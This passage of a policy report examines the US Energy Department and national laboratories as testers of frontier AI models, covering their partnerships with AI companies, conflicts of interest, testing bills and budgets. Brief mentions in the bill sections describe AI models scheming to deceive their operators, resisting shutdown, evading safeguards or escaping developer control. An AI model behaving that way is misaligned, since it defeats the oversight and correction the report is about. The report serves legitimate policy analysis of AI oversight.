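OpenAI also promised "careful and selective review of use cases" on Venado, with safety advice from its researchers with security clearances, according to the Albuquerque Journal. A weapons laboratory that may one day have to report a danger in an OpenAI model therefore answers to the company, to some extent, for how it uses that model.

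### The scientists' session of February 2025

On 28 February 2025, four weeks after the Venado announcement, scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields. OpenAI organised the event, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic*. On the day, the company put attendance at over 1,000, and it later gave a figure of 1,500. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* also reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. That is about five prompts per question and 13 per scientist, which is enough for a first impression of a model but not a thorough test.

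Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the day as a systematic evaluation, and the rules partly support that description. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), scientists captured and reviewed their own prompts and the models' answers, so the record did not depend on the companies. They could also check an answer with another AI tool if they added a full record of that run to the collection.

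The event was also good publicity. Anthropic, which had launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same week, called it a milestone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, joined the Secretary of Energy at Oak Ridge to hear from participants. This arrangement does little harm to a trial of whether scientists find a model useful, but it would be a poor one for a safety test, because the company running the event wanted the scientists to like its product.

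### The Grok pilot

Livermore began piloting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, at the end of June 2025. Staff used it to answer general questions, summarise information and create documents. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* reported on the pilot in early 2026, when DOE's inventory of its AI uses still listed pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment as in progress. A pilot can reasonably be part of a test, but this one had already run for more than six months.

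Grok posted racist and antisemitic comments in July 2025, soon after the pilot began. A coalition of more than 30 advocacy groups has repeatedly asked the White House budget office to remove Grok from federal agencies. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, one of those groups, warned that an agency using Grok to summarise documents could carry the model's biases into the text.

In September 2025 the government announced an agreement that lets federal agencies use Grok for 42 cents per organisation. It is unclear whether Livermore's pilot falls under that agreement, but such a low price removes one common reason to test a product first, which is to avoid wasting money.

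The unfinished tests presumably concerned whether Grok was fit for office work, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. Still, one of the laboratories best equipped to examine AI began using Grok before finishing its tests.

### The Genesis agreements and pledges

On 18 December 2025 DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations that wanted to work on the Genesis Mission. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as chip makers and cloud companies. All 24 had answered a DOE request for information or already had a related project with the department and its laboratories, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). At the same time, Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 laboratories accelerated access to its scientific models and agents, as PYMNTS's *24 Companies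 Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* reported.

DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to organise this cooperation. By July it included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations, and by November it had about 70 participating organisations. According to DOE, its working groups cover model validation among other subjects, so companies may have a say in how the mission checks models like their own.

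The pledges grew quickly. In July the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments, including computing, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. On 8 October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. In November FedScoop put industry's total at $2.5 billion.

The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1 billion and $500 million, together 62.5% of October's total, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each. These three developers, whose frontier models the government has agreements to test, account for about 21% of the total.

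The figures are not equivalent to cash. A company probably values donated computing time at its usual prices, although filling idle machines costs it less. Amazon Web Services will provide up to $50 million in credits over three years. In the slide presentation *Genesis Mission*, Myshatyn (2026) writes only that consortium members "intend to contribute".

The table lists six companies' ties to the laboratories. An agreement with CAISI means that laboratory staff may help test a company's models, but it does not show that they have.

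| Company | Used at the laboratories | Support for Genesis | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 on Venado, and other models across the laboratories | Memorandum and $200 million pledge | Los Alamos study of novices; CAISI agreement |
| Anthropic | Claude at Livermore, at least until the dispute of February 2026 | Memorandum and $150 million pledge | NNSA nuclear tests; CAISI agreement |
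| Google | AI co-scientist, on offer to all 17 laboratories | Memorandum and $150 million pledge | CAISI agreement |
| xAI | Grok pilot at Livermore | Memorandum | CAISI agreement |
| Microsoft | Work with OpenAI on the Venado deployment | Memorandum | CAISI agreement |
| Nvidia | Chips in Venado | Memorandum and $1 billion pledge | None announced |

Anthropic made its pledge seven months after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. It is unclear whether DOE still applied that order.

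### Can the laboratories examine their own suppliers?

The argument against using the laboratories as examiners is that examiners should not depend on those they examine, and the laboratories rely on AI companies for models and computing. A laboratory that depends on a company may soften its findings, or outsiders may suspect it of doing so even when it is honest.

The rule against dependence, taken literally, would forbid almost any test of a proprietary model, because the tester needs the developer's permission to run it. CAISI depends on companies in this way too. A more workable rule is that an examiner should not lose something it needs by reporting a bad result. An auditor, for example, has to get a client's accounts from the client, but should not depend on that client for most of its income.

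Under this version of the rule, a laboratory could be worse off for finding a danger. Suppose a Livermore expert found that a new Claude model could help someone design a weapon. Anthropic might respond by making Claude refuse more questions about nuclear physics, which would make it less useful to Livermore's own scientists. The company could avoid this by giving the laboratory a less restricted version, but then the laboratory would need another favour from the company it had just criticised.

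How much the laboratories depend on companies is also debatable. They own some of the world's fastest supercomputers, build some models themselves and can choose among several suppliers. When Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic, he gave them six months to do so, assuming that they could manage without it.

They rely much more on the industry as a whole. Spread over three years, $2.5 billion in pledges would come to about $830 million a year, or 1.8 times the most that the Senate's draft budget would allow for Genesis work at DOE in fiscal year 2027. This comparison favors the companies because it accepts their own valuations of their pledges. Still, Gil told FedScoop that limited funding is "why partnerships are important".

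This pattern makes some findings riskier for a laboratory than others. A laboratory that reports a danger in one company's model can switch to a competitor's. If it found that every leading model could help with a weapon and recommended restricting them all, it would be in dispute with many of its partners at once.

There is no clear public example of a laboratory softening a finding for a company. The Los Alamos study of novices is the best place to look because its results are public, and the evidence from it is mixed. The laboratory's early claim that AI could improve novices' skills went beyond the data it later published. This was good advertising, but it exaggerated a danger rather than hiding one. The researchers also reported that the model invented equipment instructions, which reflected badly on OpenAI.

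Outsiders cannot look for similar signs in the nuclear tests because the results are secret. The appearance of independence matters more for these tests, since the public has to judge the examiner without seeing the results.

### Who does both jobs

The roles overlap most clearly at NNSA, which tests models for nuclear risk and oversees the laboratories that use them for weapons work. In August 2025 its acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, welcomed the use of OpenAI's models on Venado to help with the weapons laboratories' "most pressing national security problems".

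These roles also overlap within one office at Los Alamos, the National Security AI Office. Its director, Jason Pruet, spoke for the laboratory when it announced the Venado deal, and he publicly welcomed the arrival of OpenAI's model. Nick Generous belonged to the office by November 2025, and a month later he and his colleagues posted their study of OpenAI's o1 and novices. This does not show that Pruet influenced the study or that Generous had any part in the deal.

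Livermore uses Claude, began the Grok pilot and runs the Mjölnir testbed. Its conflict of interest is milder than these roles suggest, because Mjölnir's users run the tests themselves, so Livermore does not have to evaluate its own supplier.

The roles of partner and examiner are better separated at the department level than at the laboratories. Under the 2024 agreement between the departments, Commerce negotiates access to models for testing, while Gil's office at DOE leads the Genesis partnerships, so the official hoping for a company's pledge is not the one asking for its model. The laboratories do both kinds of work, and DOE does not appear to have published a rule that would stop a scientist from grading a model while working on a project with its developer.

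### Public money and limits on outside work

The laboratories get most of their money from the government, which gives them some protection from pressure by the companies whose models they test. A Livermore physicist should earn the same salary whether Claude passes a test or fails. DOE also paid for the first Genesis awards out of Trump's 2025 tax law and other appropriations, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). An evaluation firm that depends on developers' fees has much less of this protection.

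Project money offers less protection. DOE required large teams applying to its $293 million Genesis competition to have a private partner, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. A scientist who offended a partner could put a multimillion-dollar project at risk. Inventions may also be at stake, because teams typically own what they invent and the government gets rights to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

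The Federation of American Scientists proposes using the Defense Department's research centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409 because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. The centres therefore do not rely on developers' money and have no stake in whether a particular model meets the government's threshold. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

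Part of this case applies to DOE. Its 16 contractor-run laboratories have the same legal status as the defence centres, the same general duty to avoid conflicts of interest, and their own secure buildings and specialists. The absence of developers' money carries over less well, because companies are giving the Genesis Mission computing, models and some direct funding. DOE has not specified whether any of the cash comes from frontier developers or reaches a laboratory that tests their models. A limit on paid outside work might also not cover a model that a company supplies free.

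Federal research centres must disclose their activities to their sponsor, but the laboratories' sponsor is DOE, which is asking companies for help. The defence centres partly share this problem, since the Pentagon also uses commercial AI. Their advantage is that, under the Federation's proposal, they would check another agency's work and leave the decision to officials, whereas NNSA judges models that its own laboratories use.

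### What partnership adds to a test

Close ties can make the laboratories better examiners. This matters because missing a danger through incompetence does as much harm as hiding it out of bias. A tester who gives a model poor instructions may wrongly conclude that it can't do something, and a scientist who uses the model every day is less likely to make that mistake. A company may also be more willing to share an unreleased model, or one without its usual safeguards, with people it already works with.

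This is a good argument against keeping the laboratories away from AI companies altogether, but it justifies only the ties that teach scientists about the models. Free computing for fusion research, for example, does little to help a weapons physicist grade a model's answers. The laboratories could also learn about the models by paying the ordinary price for access.

DOE could reduce the conflict of interest without ending the partnerships. It could keep graders off projects with the developers they grade and publish who paid for the models and computing in each test. It could also have a laboratory without ties to the developer repeat the grading. That would be difficult for nuclear tests of OpenAI's models, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia hold much of the knowledge needed to check the answers, and all three share the company's model on Venado.

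### Espionage and cyberattack

Jacob Wentz of CSIS objects to the ties for a different reason, arguing that they give spies and hackers a larger target. Countries that lag in AI want unreleased model weights and training data, and the laboratories hold research related to nuclear weapons. When a company and a laboratory share systems, someone who breaks in to steal the company's secrets may also find the laboratory's.

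As the laboratories strengthen their own defences, attackers have more reason to reach shared data through a partner with weaker security. Wentz gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used compromised cloud accounts and stolen API keys (codes that let a program use an online service) to collect sensitive data.

The risk grows with the number of partners because a single careless one can cause a breach. If each of the 24 organisations that signed memorandums held shared data and had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. With 70 organisations, it would be about 76%. The 2% is invented, and many partners will hold nothing sensitive, so the example shows only how quickly small risks add up.

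Wentz also worries that a thief looking for commercial secrets might enter a system close to nuclear work, and that the United States might mistake the theft for reconnaissance of its nuclear forces and retaliate harshly. He suggests that this prospect could deter some attackers. That would require them to know which systems are close to nuclear work, which the laboratories have good reason to keep secret.

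He wants the partnerships to continue. AI on the laboratories' computers could reveal problems in the nuclear stockpile or detect intruders in real time. He recommends checking the identity of anyone who joins the American Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories. He wants the government to classify frontier AI as critical infrastructure, which would entitle developers to more federal help against attacks. He also wants Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

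Wentz's argument applies more strongly to the cloud services that link Genesis partners than to Venado, whose classified network is harder to reach from outside. It also applies to testing, because an examiner who needs a copy of an unreleased model has to move and store its weights, even at a laboratory that has never bought anything from the developer.

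## Bills that would make testing compulsory

In late 2026, developers still submit models for federal testing voluntarily, including under Executive Order 14409. CBS News reported in September that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the review "productive".

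That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to do this, and two bills would assign the testing to DOE.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, while the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill would make testing compulsory for companies, whereas the DOE risk programme proposed in the failed FASST bill of 2024 would have been voluntary.

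The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's reporting rule. It would not cover a smaller model, even one with dangerous skill in chemistry. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use counts as a developer. The bill sets no minimum company size, so a start-up that retrained a large open-weight model could have the same duties as the firm that built it.

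Developers would have to take part in a DOE evaluation programme and give the energy secretary whatever the secretary needed for it. That could include source code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. With the weights, testers could fine-tune a model or remove its safeguards without the company's help.

Nobody could release a covered system, including by selling access or publishing the weights, without meeting these duties. Developers would have to take part in testing, but their models would not have to pass. If DOE found that a model gave amateurs real help in making a nerve agent, the department would send the developer a report on the risks and could recommend ways to contain them, but under this bill the developer could still release the model. The bill also leaves unclear whether a company could release a model while DOE was still testing it.

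The bar does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, but a developer must take part once it takes steps to begin training. That early start matters because the advocacy groups complain in their letter about incidents in which companies lost control of unreleased models.

Under the bill, a company that broke the rules would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. That minimum is 73% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but less than 1% for one with $50 billion. The bill sets no maximum, so a larger fine could still deter the biggest companies.

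### What DOE would test for

DOE would have to set up the programme within 90 days of the bill's enactment. The programme would run standardised, classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, it would also arrange outside assessments and "blind model evaluations". The bill does not define blind evaluations, but hiding a model's identity from the people grading it would reduce the risk that a laboratory favours its own supplier.

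The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming (deceiving the people who design or operate the system). It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) gives these social harms as much prominence as national security.

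The list is odd for DOE, because the department has no special knowledge of labour markets and the bill never mentions the national laboratories, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by name. Some definitions are also very loose. Read literally, "loss of control" covers any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions, which includes a chatbot ignoring a word limit as well as one resisting shutdown.

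The programme's main purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards and licensing requirements, and would then update the plan every year. DOE would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not require DOE to publish test results.

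The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. That was still its latest action in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill will expire if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### A narrower bill on nuclear risk

In 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that fits DOE's expertise much better. Their AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act, would create a nuclear evaluation programme in DOE, drawing on the national laboratories. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the programme would test whether a system could generate sensitive nuclear information, get around its safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably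 when the stakes are high.

The bill would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years. They would have to give DOE secure access and technical information, with protection for trade secrets. DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the programme's seven-year life.

Compared with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the spending threshold spares small companies and universities, but it could also miss a cheaply built model that reasons well about physics. That tradeoff is reasonable if only the richest companies can build the most capable models, but the gap becomes serious if others can catch up by copying or modifying those models.

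The ATOMIC Act would again give NNSA a published instruction to test for nuclear risk, this time in law, after President Trump rescinded NSM-25. It would not change chemical or biological testing. On 19 November, Jacobs and Maloy joined Representative Don Beyer in announcing plans for wider AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

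### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy outline from November 2026, would instead have the laboratories help write the rules and a separate team of federal examiners check whether companies follow them.

The laboratories would work with NIST and with the defence, intelligence and health agencies on a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

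One of its two models is DOE's system for categorizing nuclear facilities. DOE puts a facility in category 1 if an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, category 2 if they could be significant across the site, and category 3 if they would stay local. The category depends mainly on the amount and form of radioactive material the facility holds. The other is the set of four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes.

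DOE assigns a facility's hazard category before giving credit for safety equipment, so good filters do not make a building full of plutonium low-hazard. Applying the same principle to AI would mean rating a model with its refusals and classifiers switched off, then checking whether its safeguards were strong enough for that rating. A model that could plan a pathogen's synthesis would stay in a high category even if it almost always refused to do so.

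Models are harder to rate than nuclear facilities. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no unit for how much a model helps with a weapon, and the uplift trials show how hard that help is to measure. A facility's category stays the same until someone brings in more material, whereas a model can become more dangerous after release when users fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. The agencies would have to rate models again after such changes, and they might never learn of changes to open-weight models.

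The examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to buildings and systems. The framework compares them to the federal staff who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. It does not specify which agency would employ them or whether they could stop a release.

A third part of the outline covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Models would need independent tests before deployment, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed a serious risk could be liable for the resulting harm. If lawmakers applied these rules to NNSA's own weapons work, they would cover some of the models the laboratories use, but the outline does not mention the laboratories.

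### Proposals that give the lead to others

Most other proposals from 2026 put the Commerce Department or a new body in charge. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the bills, including the FRONTIER Act and Senator Mark Warner's plan for NIST-led testing. Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

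Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies much as the government licenses national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body that might regulate the industry from within. He is unusual in giving the national laboratories a role, in tests related to national security, according to InfoCom's *Ο Χασάμπης προτείνει παγκόσμιο φορέα ελέγχου για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026).

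| Proposal | Form | Who would examine models | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Independent auditors | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Cantwell framework | Outline | Government and independent experts, using NIST standards | Failure to meet federal safeguards in an audit before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
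| Sanders-Casar | Bill in both chambers | A new federal department | A halt to advanced development until regulators set safety requirements |
| Jayapal framework | Outline | A new charter authority, using isolated government facilities | Refusal of federal approval for a high-risk system |
| Hassabis proposal | Essay | A standards body funded mainly by industry | Failure in a test, if the scheme became compulsory |

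These plans could easily leave out nuclear risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could halt a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An NNSA finding that a model could correct a flawed nuclear bomb design would not appear to be grounds for a halt. Agencies other than Commerce would also lose any power to suspend a model.

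The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Such an order could limit the damage from a rogue agent, but it would come too late if a user had already copied a weapon design.

### Which agency should examine models?

DOE controls Restricted Data, an advantage Congress cannot easily give to anyone else. A new agency could obtain clearances and secure buildings, but it would need years to train weapons designers, and the country has little reason to want a second group. Any serious test of AI for nuclear risks will therefore involve DOE, whichever agency is in charge.

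DOE's other advantages matter less. Its supercomputers are useful for large automated attacks, but running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so other agencies could rent what they need. DOE also has long experience of handling hazardous material safely, but largely at its own sites, and the department does not license commercial nuclear power plants.

Until 1975, DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics argued that it was too lenient with an industry it was trying to build. Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of its other work to an agency that DOE later absorbed. An AI licensing office inside DOE would again combine promotion and regulation, since the department now runs the Genesis Mission with the companies it would examine.

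Commerce already has testing agreements with the main developers and experience across cyber, biological and autonomy risks. It has less of a stake in building AI, but it has some ties to Genesis. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST signed a memorandum with DOE's Office of Science in August 2026 to advance AI work under the mission. A new body could avoid such ties, but it would have to recruit staff and negotiate access to the laboratories while companies continued to release models.

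Dividing the work between agencies makes more sense than giving it all to one. DOE should run compulsory nuclear tests, as the ATOMIC Act proposes, and advise on classified chemical and biological questions. Commerce or a new regulator should run the other tests and decide whether a company may release a model. DOE would then report its findings without having to decide whether to block a release by a company it partners with. The laboratories would still have a conflict of interest, so the regulator would need its own cleared staff who could question those findings.

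### Staff, money and time

Making companies submit their models would not give the government enough people to test them. The average number of models under test equals the number submitted each year multiplied by the length of a test in years. If, for illustration, developers submitted 20 models a year and each test took six specialists 30 days, an average of 20 × 30/365, or about 1.6, models would be under test at once, requiring about ten specialists. If each test took a year, roughly as long as NNSA spent questioning Claude, 20 models would be under test at once, requiring 120 specialists. Releases tend to come in clusters, so a real programme would also need some spare capacity.

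Automated tests could keep most reviews short, so experts could concentrate on models whose scores had risen sharply. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first and retiring those that no longer reflect what models can do.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill authorises no money for the testing programme and does not reserve the fines for it. DOE would have to use existing funds or wait for Congress to appropriate more. If it used existing funds, NNSA might have to take weapons scientists off stockpile work to grade AI models on the nuclear tests. Jayapal proposes charging companies fees for their charters. A compulsory fee is safer than a donation because a company cannot withhold it after a bad result.

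Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now has ties to OpenAI, wrote in June that officials had fired the new director of CAISI, Commerce's AI centre, within days of his appointment. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he also cites reports that the remaining staff were under a stop-work order for much of the recent crisis over advanced cyber models and could not even communicate with other agencies. The centre has since resumed at least some work, and helped write federal guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. But a law that relied on CAISI would need to protect it from such interruptions as well as fund it.

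A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* doubts that any agency could certify a model as safe, because the science is immature and most of the expertise is in private companies. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as a guarantee, but a weaker objection to compulsory testing for specific dangers, especially nuclear ones, where the government knows more than the companies do.

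### Prospects in the new Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives.

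Some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The bill most favourable to DOE could still struggle in that committee, because Cantwell, its senior Democrat, may return as chair and her own plan relies on NIST.

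Supporters could also attach a testing requirement to a bill that Congress is likely to pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties were trying in November to add limits on chip exports to the fiscal year 2027 version. A narrow measure like the ATOMIC Act would be easier to add than a whole licensing system, and a president would find it harder to veto because that would mean vetoing the defence budget too.

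## Whether the agenda moved from testing models to building them

In 2024, NNSA was questioning Claude about nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos was planning its study of novices with OpenAI. Two years later, DOE's main AI programme was the Genesis Mission, which builds AI for science and does not require tests for dangerous capabilities. NNSA probably still tested models for nuclear risk, but on a nearly flat budget, while Congress added hundreds of millions of dollars for building and using AI.

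### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A move from testing to building could mean that testing shrank, perhaps because DOE lost staff, money or access to models. Testing could also have continued while building grew much faster. Or it may have moved into classified settings or to other agencies, so that DOE only seems to do less of it.

Suppose DOE spends $20 million a year on testing models and $500 million on building AI, then raises the budget for building to $1.2 billion. Testing falls from 3.8% of the total to 1.6%, although its own budget has not changed. Anyone following the department through its press releases would see testing almost disappear. They would see much the same if DOE had closed its testing programme, or had doubled it and classified all the results.

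Announcements are therefore a poor guide. Budgets and organisation charts are better because DOE publishes them even for offices whose work is secret.

### The founding documents

Testing had a clearer place in FASST than in Genesis. In a FASST document from May 2024, the Department of Energy (2024) listed its duties under President Biden's AI order. These included leading, through NNSA, the effort to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and developing tests and "model guardrails". But these duties came from the order, so DOE would have had them without FASST.

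President Trump's Genesis order, as printed in the Federal Register, uses the word "risk" only twice, both times in a phrase about "risk-based" security measures, and never uses "safety". Section 6 is titled "Evaluation and Reporting", but it concerns the programme's own progress. Elsewhere in the order, AI agents do the testing and evaluating, and they examine scientific hypotheses and experimental results.

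| | FASST, 2024 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Build data, computers, models and applications for science, energy and security | Build a platform that speeds up research with AI |
| Testing commercial models for weapons risk | NNSA's existing red-teaming, as a small part of the plan | Not mentioned |
| Testing the programme's own models | DOE planned to test and validate them | No test for dangerous capabilities required |
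| Main protection against misuse | Guardrails and risk evaluation | Vetting of users, cybersecurity, and rules on secrecy and exports |
| Risk programme in law | Proposed in the Senate bill, which failed | None |
| Status | Proposal | Executive order in force |

Comparing the FASST documents with the Genesis order makes the change look sharper than it was. DOE wrote the FASST documents while it was under presidential orders to test models and was asking Congress for money. An executive order is shorter and does not have to describe everything a department does. NSM-25, which instructed NNSA to test for nuclear risk, was still formally in force when Trump signed the Genesis order, so he had no need to repeat that instruction. The gap in published instructions appeared seven months later, in June 2026, when he rescinded NSM-25.

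FASST was also mainly a programme to build models. If Congress had fully funded it, DOE would have started training large models in 2025, and people might now be asking whether a programme designed by Biden's officials had moved the agenda from testing to building. Trump left out the smaller part of the plan, which dealt with risk.

### Money for testing

DOE does not appear to publish a budget line for evaluating AI models. NNSA does this work through a subprogramme called Nuclear Threat Science, which also studies improvised nuclear bombs, radiological devices and stolen weapons. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) describes the subprogramme as NNSA's lead for understanding how AI, particularly language models, changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

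The table shows its budget alongside the main published figures for computing and AI development. The amounts in the right-hand column come from different programmes, so they do not form a trend.

| Fiscal year | Nuclear Threat Science | Computing and AI development |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $147.7 million | $1.02 billion for advanced scientific computing, only part of it for AI |
| 2025 | $148.0 million | $1.15 billion requested for the same computing programme |
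| 2026 | $148.0 million, after a request for $190.5 million | $265 million in one-off funds from the 2025 tax law |
| 2027 | $200.1 million requested | $1.2 billion requested for the AI and quantum office |

Congress refused the 29% increase that NNSA wanted for 2026 and kept the subprogramme's budget flat. If prices rose by 3% a year, the 2026 budget bought about 5% less than the 2024 one. NNSA then asked for 35% more for 2027, but in early December 2026 DOE was still on a stopgap budget and the increase had not been approved.

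NNSA's plans for the money became slightly more ambitious. For 2026 it wanted to "maintain" its framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability, while in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* it wanted to "advance" it. Some of the new money would pay for studying what an adversary could do by combining AI tools with open-source codes, and whether AI can defeat current rules for protecting information. In both years NNSA promised to keep experts who could evaluate frontier models at the appropriate level of secrecy.

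These passages are good evidence against the claim that nuclear testing of AI models stopped, because NNSA wrote them to justify specific sums to Congress, whose members can ask what the money bought. But they describe plans, and NNSA could have moved money from its work on stolen weapons to its work on AI, or the other way, without changing the flat total.

The wider budget request suggests that NNSA's leaders value this kind of work. According to Department of Energy budget tables, they asked for 29% more for nuclear counterterrorism and incident response, the programme that contains Nuclear Threat Science, and 10% less for NNSA's other non-proliferation programmes. Just over half of the counterterrorism and counterproliferation money would go to Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the laboratories that know the most about weapon design.

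The largest cut, 26%, would fall on Global Material Security, which protects nuclear and radioactive material and tries to stop smuggling. This is an awkward choice if the Frontier Model Forum is right that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, because NNSA would learn more about what a model can teach terrorists while spending less on keeping uranium and plutonium from them.

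### Money for building

In 2024, building models already received far more money than testing them. The budget of DOE's advanced scientific computing programme was almost seven times that of Nuclear Threat Science. The computing programme pays for supercomputers, networks and mathematics as well as AI, but the House Science Committee (2024) attributed a proposed 13% increase in the programme's budget for 2025 partly to AI development.

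The clearest new funding was the $265 million from Trump's 2025 tax law. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* confirms that $115 million of this was for NNSA's missions. NNSA could perhaps use some of that money for testing, but Congress provided it for applying AI to NNSA's own work. By comparison, Congress raised the annual budget of Nuclear Threat Science by about $0.3 million between fiscal years 2024 and 2026.

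The Office of Management and Budget described a $1.2 billion commitment to AI for 2027 as underlying virtually everything DOE does. That is six times the entire request for Nuclear Threat Science. If a tenth of that subprogramme's money went to testing AI models, the AI commitment would be 60 times the amount spent on testing.

Part of the $1.2 billion is probably existing spending under a new label. Exchange Monitor's *White House requests $32.8 billion for NNSA in fiscal 2027 topline* reported that the money would support supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, which DOE was already funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request* explains that the administration created several new accounts to match the department's reorganisation, including a large one for AI and quantum technology. Both chambers have also rejected the request.

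The growth began before Genesis. In May 2025, six months before Trump launched the mission, DOE's inspector general was asking for money to oversee a "new and expanding artificial intelligence program", which the office listed among the department's high-risk areas. The previous year, the office could fund oversight of only about 6% of DOE's 419 programmes and activities.

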